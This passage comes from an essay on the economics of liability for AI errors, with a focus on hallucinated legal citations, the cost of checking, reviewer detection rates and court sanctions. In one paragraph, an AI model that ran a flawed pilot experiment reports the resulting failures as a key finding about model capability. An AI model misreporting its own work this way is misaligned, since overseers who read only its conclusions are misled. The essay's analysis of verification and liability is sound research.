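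The table shows the combined gain to user and developer per decision, using the original values. This is also the gain to society, because whoever is liable compensates the injured person in full. The last column gives the gain when users can see how accurate the tool is.

| Baseline accuracy | Cost of a check | User liability | Developer liability | User liability, accuracy visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
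| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.04 | 2.19 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.92 | 2.19 | 2.22 |

Developer liability yields nothing at a baseline of 0.2 because the developer expects reckless users and large damages and so does not sell the tool. Withholding the tool limits the harm careless users can do under the rule.

When checking costs 0.2, user liability is better for baseline accuracies from about 0.14 to 0.65. When checking costs more than about 0.75, user liability is never better. De Chiara and colleagues prove that, in general, user liability can be better only where it makes the user check. If users don't check under either rule, making them liable doesn't improve their behavior, and society loses the improvement that a liable developer would have made.

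For acts that are safe enough to take without advice, developer liability is always the better rule. The user acts on a favourable recommendation without checking it, whoever is liable. If she acts against the tool's advice, she pays for the harm under either rule. The only difference is that the developer invests if it is liable and does not otherwise.

### Why the best rule changes as AI improves

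These results imply that liability should fall on the user while AI is too inaccurate to trust but accurate enough to be worth checking, and on the developer once it is accurate enough that checking adds little. The switch should come before users stop checking. In the example, a liable user would keep checking up to an accuracy of 0.89, but developer liability is already better from 0.65, where the tool is wrong about 17% of the time.

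A lower cost of checking has the opposite effect. If the cost of a check falls from 0.2 to 0.05, user liability remains the better rule up to a baseline of about 0.75. Software that compares an output with its sources could delay the point at which liability should shift to the developer, even as AI tools improve. Whether liability should shift in a given field depends on whether the tools improve faster than the cost of checking falls, so it would be hard to defend a fixed date for the shift or a single threshold for every use of AI.

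Better checking can also make the tool less accurate. The user with a reputational loss of 20 checks even though the developer is liable, so the developer pays only for the one in five hallucinations that her checks miss. It therefore raises accuracy from a baseline of 0.5 to only 0.53, instead of the 0.63 it would choose if she never checked. Some of this reduction is sensible, because there is less point in preventing errors that the user would catch anyway. But the developer ignores what greater accuracy is worth to her, so it may reduce accuracy too much.

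Improving a tool's baseline accuracy can also reduce the total gain from using it. When the tool becomes just good enough for a user protected from damages to stop checking, the errors she used to catch get through.

Most of the case for developer liability disappears if users can see how accurate a tool is. They will pay more for a more accurate one, so the developer has a reason to invest in accuracy even without being liable. User liability is then efficient throughout and does better than every alternative in the table. A regulator could therefore try to make accuracy visible instead of moving liability to the developer. That means measuring a particular product on a particular task because, as Williams warns, experience with one task is a poor guide to another.

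A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise attracts users and commits the company to spending more on avoiding infringement, because it will have to pay if infringement occurs.

### Conditional liability

Conditional liability is meant to give both parties a reason to take care: the user pays for the loss if she did not check the output, and the developer pays if she did. In the example, with a checking cost of 0.2 and a baseline accuracy of 0.5, the total gain is 1.19, compared with 1.12 under user liability and 0.99 under developer liability. Conditional liability remains the best of the three up to a baseline accuracy of about 0.71.

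Under the conditional rule, a check gives the user legal protection as well as information, so she checks too often. When a check costs 1, a fully liable user stops checking once the AI's accuracy reaches 0.53, and a conditionally liable user stops at 0.66. Above 0.66 she does not check, so the developer owes nothing and has no reason to improve the tool. This is why plain developer liability becomes better than the conditional rule as AI improves.

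These figures assume that a court can find out what the check revealed, so that a user who found a hallucination and went ahead anyway is still liable. If the court can see only that she checked, the user in the example goes ahead whatever she finds, because her expected reputational loss is smaller than her gain. She then checks only to shift the loss to the developer, and when a check costs 0.2 she keeps doing so up to an accuracy of 0.95. At a baseline of 0.5, the total gain falls to 0.86, which is lower than if the developer were liable unconditionally.

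The incentives are stranger still for acts that are safe enough to take without advice. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1 and the tool's accuracy is 0.5. After a favourable recommendation, the chance of harm is 3.6% and the user's expected damages are 0.71. She will go ahead whatever a check finds, so she values it only as protection from liability, and she loses that protection if the check exposes a hallucination. A check that catches 80% of hallucinations is therefore worth 0.14 to her, while one that catches 50% is worth 0.36. If each costs 0.2, she will buy only the less effective one.

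Conditional liability therefore works only as well as the evidence of checking allows. A lawyer's certificate that she reviewed a document shows only that she claims to have reviewed it. Records made by the software while she works would be better evidence, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* lists audit-trail requirements among the measures that would make deployers spend more on verification. An institution that can see how much its workers check can reward checking directly, an option that Huang and colleagues examine.

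De Chiara and colleagues concede that the legal costs of proving these things may be unreasonably high. They find that user liability can still be the best rule when, among other conditions, the user has little reputation at stake and nobody can prove what her check found.

The model also assumes that a user either checks or doesn't. In practice, the lawyer with eight citations could look them up, read the cases or redo the research, and call any of these a check. A court applying conditional liability would have to decide whether she did enough, which is the ordinary negligence question of what reasonable care required. If the court required only checks that were worth their cost, it would remove the incentive to check too much. It could also leave the loss with the developer when no check was worth making, which would preserve the developer's reason to invest. But to apply that rule, the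 court would need to know how accurate the tool was, and the developer is the party with that information.

### Users who cannot pay

De Chiara and colleagues assume that whoever is liable can pay in full. In their example, where the loss is 20, a user with assets below about 9.3 would never check, because she has too little to lose. User liability would then lead to no checking and no investment by the developer.

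Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, analyse this problem for products such as guns and cars. They assume many manufacturers compete and buyers can see how safe each product is. If buyers can pay for all the harm they cause, making them solely liable gives the best possible result. Buyers then take care, pay extra for safety features that are worth the cost, and buy the right amount.

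Buyers who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause take too little care, want cheap and dangerous products, and buy too many of them. Hay and Spier propose residual manufacturer liability, under which the buyer pays as much as she can and the manufacturer pays the rest. Buyers still take too little care, because they are liable only for what they can pay. But manufacturers have the right incentive to design safer products, and because prices rise to reflect the harm, people buy fewer products.

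The remedy can fail when buyers differ. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of buyers harm nobody and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm, which they cannot pay for, and value it at $310.01. If only buyers are liable, the price is $10 and everybody buys. This is the best outcome, because even the dangerous buyers value the product at a cent more than its full cost of $310, including the harm. If the manufacturer must cover the harm, the average cost per buyer is $13. The harmless buyers won't pay that much, so the price rises to $310 and only the dangerous buyers are left.

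An AI developer that must pay for harm caused by careless users may likewise set a price that drives away careful ones. This is less of a problem if the developer can tell the two groups apart and charge them different prices, but manufacturers in Hay and Spier's model cannot do this. Residual liability can also distort quality, because buyers who can pay for harm may choose an excessively safe product to avoid one whose price includes other people's damages. Whether residual liability is worthwhile depends on how many users cannot pay, and Hay and Spier add that the shortfall must be large enough to justify the cost of more litigation.

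Compulsory insurance makes buyers pay the cost of harm in advance, so they buy fewer dangerous products, but by itself it does not make buyers more careful or lead manufacturers to design safer products.

Developers may also be unable to pay. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, consider products such as self-driving vehicles, where AI may cause social harm too large for full liability to be practical. They find that making the developer pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can raise welfare by discouraging excessive autonomy, even when it reduces research.

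A loss can also be split between user and developer. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). De Chiara and colleagues show that giving the user a larger share improves her decisions but reduces the developer's investment. An equal split can be worse than either extreme. In the example with a checking cost of 0.2 and a baseline of 0.5, a user who pays half the damages never checks, and a developer that pays half invests half as much. The total gain is 0.84, less than under user liability or developer liability.

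Hay and Spier leave open how far liability should extend when several companies' products contribute to one injury. AI systems often involve more than one company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that where several parties can each reduce the harm, a party with no exposure to liability will spend too little on preventing it. It objects that the person who gives the final approval risks liability, while whoever built the faulty retrieval or memory component does not. A model with only one developer leaves out this problem.

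### Workers and their institutions

When the user is an employee, the firm or hospital may bear the loss from an error while the worker decides whether to check. Huang and colleagues show how far their interests can diverge. In their main example, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time by hand, and the tool gets it right 65% of the time. Success rather than failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort against its own payoff.

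If the worker hands the task over without checking, she loses 1.4 from the lower success rate. She will do so whenever doing the task by hand would take effort worth more than that. The institution loses 2.6 from the same decision and saves at most 1.5, because a task never takes more than 5 units of effort. It is therefore worse off every time a worker hands over a task unchecked, although many workers would choose to.

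Improving the tool can make this worse. Suppose its success rate rises to 70%, so the worker now loses only 0.7 by handing the task over. A worker who is poor at checking, and who used to do the task by hand with 1 unit of effort, now gives it to the tool. The institution loses 1.3 in quality and saves 0.3 in effort, so the better tool leaves it worse off by 1.0.

To show how real data could supply the figures for their model, Huang and colleagues use the records of one clinician diagnosing 38 patient cases. Working alone, the clinician got every finding right in 45% of cases and the AI did so in 37%. Together they did so in 39%. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with the AI's output. Huang and colleagues infer from these numbers that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. Thirty-eight cases from one person cannot establish a general rate, but they show that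 a professional can work faster with a tool and do worse.

Making the institution liable therefore leads to checking only if the institution can pass the incentive on to its workers. Huang and colleagues consider giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success, which helps in some cases and backfires in others. Rewarding workers for checking gets more of them to check and leaves fewer whose work gets worse, though the effect again depends on the worker's abilities.

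### One seller and rational users

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the developer has no competitors and captures the whole gain through its price. It can refuse to sell to users who would be reckless. In a competitive market, a rival with few assets could sell to those users instead, because it would never pay the full damages. De Chiara and colleagues leave competition to later work.

The result for visible accuracy seems to hold under competition, since Hay and Spier reach much the same conclusion with many sellers. Neither paper examines a market with many sellers whose accuracy is hidden, which may be the more realistic case. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that in a similar market, for finished work, cheap unaudited work drives out verified work if buyers cannot tell the two apart.

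The assumption that users are rational matters more. Users in the model cannot see what the developer has invested, but they correctly infer the tool's accuracy. Suppose a user believes the tool's accuracy is 0.9 when it is 0.5. If a check costs 0.2, she sees no need to check, and her gain per decision falls from 1.12 to 0.60. Full liability does not change her behavior, because she does not know the risk she is running.

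Research suggests that users will make such mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. When Huang and colleagues let workers overestimate the tool, more workers handed over tasks they should have kept or checked.

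Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, would also make users catch fewer hallucinations when they do check. If a check costing 0.2 catches 40% of hallucinations instead of 80%, a liable user checks only at accuracies between about 0.28 and 0.79, and developer liability is better at every baseline where anyone would use the tool. In the example, user liability can be better only if checks catch more than about 56% of hallucinations.

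*Principles for product liability with application to AI* argues that users of a widely available product will never be careful enough in aggregate, even when they are liable, so the maker should usually bear the cost of misuse. That seems too strong for a citation lookup but more plausible for a long summary or a valuation, where a tired reader can look at the output for an hour and miss its errors.

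The developer can also influence how much users have to watch. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models a manufacturer that invests in enabling its system to handle more situations without human intervention, and asks how the manufacturer and the operator should share liability. De Chiara and colleagues, by contrast, treat the cost (k) and success (m) of a check as fixed. A developer could lower k and raise m by linking each claim to its source, but neither user liability nor conditional liability gives it much reason to do so unless users can see the difference and will pay for it.

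## How often AI errs, what checking costs and how much it catches

The economic models have three inputs: the chance that an output is wrong, the cost of checking it, and the share of errors the check catches. Researchers have often measured error rates and occasionally measured checking costs. They have rarely measured the share of errors that professional reviewers catch, although the cost-based standard of care depends just as much on that share.

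### Error rates

The error rates lawyers quote most often come from two studies of tools that are now old, both of which Williams cites. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots wrongly answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues found that research products sold to lawyers gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Both ranges include answers that misdescribed real cases, so neither is a rate of invented cases.

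Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight successive versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that courts had flagged for invented cases. They looked up the more than 8,000 citations that came back and counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

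All eight models were the defaults for free ChatGPT users, so the results apply best to litigants without lawyers and to lawyers who use whatever chatbot is at hand. The results do not cover the models of 2026 or subtler errors, such as citing a real case for something it does not hold.

Even so, they are enough to show that the citation lookup is due. If a lookup costs $10 and a false citation causes a $5,000 loss, checking is due once more than about one citation in 500 is false, and the best version that Liu and colleagues tested was wrong six times that often. If errors are independent, a brief with eight citations would contain at least one false citation about 9% of the time with that version and about 42% of the time with GPT-5.1.

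Newer tests cover whole pieces of professional work. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities.

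Work that scores 65% can still have an error rate close to 100% when measured by the finished job. Much of each job was right, but Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The one exception was a basic chart, which Fable 5.1 produced acceptably at the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

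Other tests of complete jobs give similar results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an AI's work on paid freelance projects with a professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* includes 50 tax assignments in which the model must search a client's records and notice issues the client may have missed. The strongest model passed 10.8% of its attempts, where a pass required meeting 95% of the criteria.

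A model's overall rank is a poor guide to its error rate on a particular task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so a firm that chose it for its ranking would have picked the wrong tool for writing code.

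These tests may overstate how often AI makes errors that matter in law, since a tax return can meet fewer than 95% of the marking criteria and still show the right tax. The people who build the tests also have reasons to make them hard. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that the makers of APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and corporate law work, used language models to make its tasks harder, and that nobody knows how far this took them from ordinary work. A court could reasonably infer from the test results that complex AI work needs revision before anyone relies on it, but not how likely a given memo was to be wrong in a way that would hurt the client.

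### What a check costs

A long output can take less work to check than a short one. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, nobody has to read the proof to know that its steps are valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but the statement is usually a small part of the text.

Similarly, programmers can run software tests quickly, but the tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which warned of too little spending on verification, adds that the first AI products to spread widely were those whose output people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

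The cost of checking a citation depends on who is checking. Liu and colleagues report that CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, has gaps, and that commercial providers may charge up to $100 per query. If a query costs $10, checking is warranted for every ChatGPT version they tested. If it costs $100, checking is warranted only when more than about 2% of citations are false, which is true of GPT-5.1 but not of the best GPT-4o version. Canada has a free national database with nearly complete coverage of cases since 2001, so a Canadian litigant without a lawyer can run the same check for free, though it still takes time.

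Confirming that a real case exists is also much cheaper than confirming that an invented one does not. Finding the case settles the question, but a search that finds nothing may only have hit a gap in the database. Liu and colleagues' test set contained 132 genuine citations for which CourtListener returned no result. A reader who commented on Slaw's reply to Yuvaraj likewise noted from practice that a lawyer may take a long time to be sure that a case does not exist. The $10 lookup is therefore an average over many quick successes and a few expensive failures. A lawyer can usually avoid the longer search by leaving out any citation she cannot confirm.

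The total cost of checking also grows with a document's length. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations, so looking up every citation at $10 each would cost over $10,000. Reading the cases costs far more than looking them up, because the checker must find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

Errors of omission cost even more to check for. A New York judge describing the problems with AI-generated filings singled out "jurisdictional slippage", in which a filing ignores the rulings that bind the court it is addressed to. Every case in such a filing may be genuine and accurately described. Williams points out that the lawyer has to redo the work to find what is missing, so checking for omissions costs about as much as doing the task by hand.

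Lawyers measure omissions cheaply in one kind of legal work. In large lawsuits, they use software to sort a fixed collection of documents into relevant and irrelevant ones. Because the collection is fixed, a lawyer can review a random sample of the rejected documents and estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. Courts have accepted this method for more than a decade. Williams doubts that it can work for generated text, since a brief is a single piece of writing and there is no fixed list of everything it should have contained.

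That is right for briefs but probably too strong for the contract summaries in the earlier example. A firm that summarises hundreds of supplier agreements can list the terms each summary must include, then read a sample of the contracts to see which terms the tool left out.

The most expensive outputs to check are those with no agreed right answer. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes adapting a method from mathematics to law, in which a language model drafts freely and a strict, rule-based checker rejects whatever fails. It concedes that most mathematical statements can be proved or disproved, whereas legal questions often allow competing interpretations. Valuations pose a similar problem, because a second expert's disagreement does not show that a valuation is wrong.

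Research work has the same problem. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too small a budget for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The report would have looked normal to anyone who read only the conclusions, and a reviewer had to check the experiment's set-up to see the mistake.

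### Comparing the cost of writing with the cost of checking

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used seven AI models to write 5,880 deliberately false or misleading news articles on subjects such as health, finance and politics. They then had an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, check the claims. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about twelve times as much. Checking cost 3.6 times as much as writing for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive writer, and 169 times as much for articles by Grok 4.1 Fast, the cheapest. The ratio exceeded 100 for only two of the seven models.

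The ratio of checking cost to writing cost varies so much because the cost of writing does. Checking an article cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote it, while writing one cost from about a tenth of a cent to more than four cents. A ratio of 169 to 1 is irrelevant to whether a check is worth making, because the Hand test compares the cost of the check with the harm it prevents. A 22-cent check is cheap for any article that could mislead an investor or a patient.

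The ratio of checking cost to writing cost matters more for the total volume of checking. Someone with $100 could have Grok 4.1 Fast write roughly 78,000 such articles, and checking them at 21.6 cents each would cost nearly $17,000. If the writer does not check them, that cost falls on readers or, for a court filing, on opposing lawyers and judges.

The 18-cent check is also limited. The agent could search only the public web, so it could not settle claims that needed an expert or private records. *VEX-Bench* therefore measures the cheap part of fact-checking, and does so on articles designed to deceive, which may be harder to check than ordinary mistakes. A lawyer with a contract summary is in a different position, because she can settle any question about it from the contract already in her files.

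### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Yuvaraj's verification-value paradox, that checking often cancels the time AI saves, is a claim about k. Yuvaraj calls it a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, reasoning that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes cost clients and the more important checking becomes.

The reply in Slaw objects that nobody has tested the hypothesis with a time-and-motion study, which would time lawyers doing the same work with and without the tool. It adds that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a mediocre draft, including checking it, is faster than starting from a blank page. It also claims that many litigators never read the cases they cite and rely on summaries or old briefs. If that is true, manual work contains more errors than Yuvaraj assumes, and part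 of the burden he attributes to AI is checking that lawyers should have been doing anyway.

Neither side has the measurements to settle the argument, but ranking tasks by how much effort they take to check shows where each is likely to be right. Yuvaraj's hypothesis is plausible for legal research, where the main danger is a missing authority and checking is close to redoing the work. It fails for code with good tests and for extracting dates from a contract, where checking takes a fraction of the time the task does. The Slaw reply fairly criticizes him for giving a single paragraph to lawyers who never go to court, since much of their work is also quick to check.

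One finding from Liu and colleagues does support Yuvaraj. Newer versions of ChatGPT put more citations in each document and cite more obscure cases. Courts had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, but the figure for GPT-4o was as low as 105. A lawyer using the newer version has more cases to look up and is less likely to recognise them. The cost of checking a document can therefore rise even though a smaller share of its citations is false.

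Studies that time people working with AI are hard to interpret because someone who checks less also finishes sooner. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, those who had it worked about a quarter faster and produced better work. On a task the researchers had chosen because the model would get it wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants working without AI. The clinician whose 38 cases Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi analysed also worked faster with the tool but got fewer cases right. To settle the verification-value dispute, a study would have to measure time while holding the quality of the finished work constant, which neither of these did.

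*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to verify. In its model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking can fall. It also predicts that the supply of good checkers will shrink, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks and will lose that training if AI does them instead.

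This economic model is not based on measured costs, and it fits some tasks better than others. Checking a mathematical proof or a public fact no longer takes much human time, so its cost can fall along with the cost of computing. Judging whether an argument is sound or a settlement offer is wise still takes an expert's time. The prediction seems right for that kind of work, and it would mean that more outputs become like the hard-to-check valuation, where the user has to choose between relying on the tool and not using it.

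Liability may reduce the incentive to skip checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-generated briefs because sanctions and malpractice suits make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. Yet Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, and the number rises every year.

The two observations are compatible if AI use has grown faster than carelessness. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. With that much more AI-written text in filings, courts would see many more false citations even if the rate of careless filing stayed constant. The count of bad filings cannot show what share of users check, because nobody counts the filings in which a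 lawyer found an invented case and removed it.

### How many errors people catch

Measuring how many errors reviewers catch takes a controlled experiment, in which researchers plant known errors in AI output and count how many the reviewers find. Psychologists have long studied error detection in cockpits, control rooms and clinics, and Williams mentions a recent synthesis of more than fifty studies of how people rely on generative AI. But he found no such measurement for legal work, so a court has no detection rate to cite for a lawyer reading an AI-drafted brief.

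The experiments show that people tend to follow wrong advice. The consultants' 19-point drop shows this automation bias in well-paid professionals working on the kind of problem they handle for a living. They could have ignored the model and solved the problem themselves, as most of their colleagues without it did.

Several experiments have tested ways to reduce reliance on wrong AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Bućinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared advice accompanied by an explanation with designs that made people think first, by having them wait for the advice, ask for it, or commit to their own answer before seeing it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. If a firm lets its staff choose their own software, they will probably not choose a tool that makes them wait.

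Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the tool also showed its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Linking each claim to its source therefore seems to make checking easier and help people notice errors.

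Other remedies have helped less. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test or estimate quantities from pictures. Participants answered alone, then answered again after seeing AI advice altered by one of three interventions meant to prevent blind trust. The interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice. A warning that makes a lawyer doubt everything the tool produces makes her spend time checking the correct parts and may not help her find the false ones.

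These experiments mostly used members of the public answering short questions, each with one right answer. A lawyer reviewing a long draft has more expertise, but also more text to check and a deadline. The experiments show that reviewers miss errors and that a tool's design affects how many they miss, but the results cannot provide the value of m for a real case.

Some results do not depend on the exact catch rate. The $150 check of a routine contract summary is not required even if it catches every error, because the expected loss is only $60. When a mistake costs $20,000, the same check is required if it catches more than 25% of errors, and the earlier example assumed 70%. If the reviewer were no better than the clinician, who seems to have caught about 9% of the AI's errors, the check would remove only $54 of expected loss and would not be required.

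This result is uncomfortable because it appears to excuse people who are bad at checking. Courts avoid it by asking what a competent professional would catch. They could also ask why the detection rate was so low. A reviewer who catches 9% of errors by reading a summary on its own might catch most of them with the contract open beside it, and a firm that never gave her a linked copy failed to take a cheap precaution.

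People without professional training probably check much less. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts posted on Reddit by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. Most did not mention checking the advice, which is only weak evidence that they didn't, since people may check an answer and not think it worth reporting. A minority described a check, often putting the question to several AI models and comparing the replies. The authors conclude that people acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them.

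### Using AI to check AI

Having a second model check an output costs almost nothing, and AI checkers can be very accurate when given the right document. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) wrote 3,396 short descriptions of what decisions of New York's highest court had held or reasoned. About a quarter were accurate, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter described something the decision did not mention. The researchers then gave several models the full decision and one description, and asked whether the decision supported the description.

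The best models were right up to 97% of the time, but their remaining mistakes included dangerous ones, in which a model approved a description that the decision did not support. Models spotted contradictions more easily than they noticed that something was missing, and plausible invented citations caused the largest drop in accuracy. AI checkers, like human ones, are therefore weak at catching errors that the text itself does not reveal.

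Liu and colleagues used a harder task, in which the checker had to find the cases itself. They took excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI was unlikely to have written them, and planted errors in half. They also added 300 AI-written statements of what cases had held. An agent built on GPT-5 that could search legal databases and the web found 84.4% of the errors, though the rate varied widely by type of error.

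| Error | What settles it | Share found by the GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed in a quotation | The text of the opinion | 95.2% |
| Case does not exist, or has another name | A database search | More than 80% |
| Case does not support the claim | A reading of the opinion | 83.2% |
| Wrong page number | An edition with official page numbers | 52.8% |

The agent also raised many false alarms. Only about 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, so a lawyer using it would spend more than half her follow-up time on citations that were fine. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Opus 4.8, was right about 76% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors. Both test sets contain far more errors than a normal brief, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary use.

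Whether using such a checker counts as verification depends on what it compares the output with. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could look things up, but 58.2% when it had only the excerpt and its own training. An agent that opens the opinion and compares the quotation is using a source independent of the draft, even if the same company made the model that wrote it. A chatbot that answers from memory has no such source, and its answer may rest on the same misconceptions as the draft.

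*Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence, because the models share blind spots. Suppose two checkers each catch 80% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If the second misses three-quarters of the errors that the first missed, 15% get through. The Reddit users who compared several chatbots could not tell which case applied to them, because models that agree may all be making the same mistake.

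There is some indirect evidence that different models share blind spots. The agents in the citation study ran on models from different companies, but all did badly at page numbers, partly because they depended on the same incomplete public sources, a problem that switching models does not fix. About a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Software can still catch errors that people miss. The GPT-5 agent found more than ten citation mistakes that Liu and colleagues had not planted, all of them human errors in briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts. A human and an AI checker probably miss fewer of the same errors than two AI models do, which is a reason to use both.

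An AI checker can save money if it checks every citation and the lawyer looks up only those it flags. If 5% of 1,000 citations are false, and each lookup costs $10 and each uncaught false citation $5,000, as before, looking up every citation costs $10,000 and lets through errors worth about $2,500. If an AI checker instead catches 84% of the false citations and wrongly flags one genuine citation in ten, the lawyer looks up 137 citations for $1,370. But the software misses eight false ones, which brings the expected total to about $43,000. On these assumptions, looking up only the flagged citations costs less overall only if a false citation would cost less than about $1,100. The assumed rate of false alarms favors the software, since the GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged a quarter of the genuine citations that CourtListener lacked.

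## What courts have decided about unchecked AI output

Unlike experiments, court decisions involve errors that nobody planted and people who missed them while working for clients under deadlines. Judges often worked out afterwards who had looked at what. But a decision exists only where somebody noticed the error, which limits what the decisions can show about checking.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known record, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and generally leaves out mere allegations. The list held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. American court records are easier to search than most, so the American share does not show that American lawyers are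 more careless. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 on 23 November.

The list includes lawyers, people without lawyers, and some experts and judges. Lawyers and self-represented litigants had used chatbots most often, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

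The number of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven weeks or so of the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though the figure may rise as more decisions come to light. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but more careful lawyers would also reduce the number of cases, and the two explanations can't be told apart from the count alone.

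### Cases that did not exist

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger said that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. The airline replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had a research subscription with limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find seven of the cases cited in the resulting brief. When the judge ordered copies, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for them and filed what it produced.

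Schwartz explained that a case might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. An empty search result is ambiguous, but he could have left out any case he couldn't find.

Judge Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* that using a reliable AI tool is not improper in itself, but that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge named on an opinion the AI had invented. The sanction rested heavily on the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" after the cases were challenged, when they stood by them without checking that they existed.

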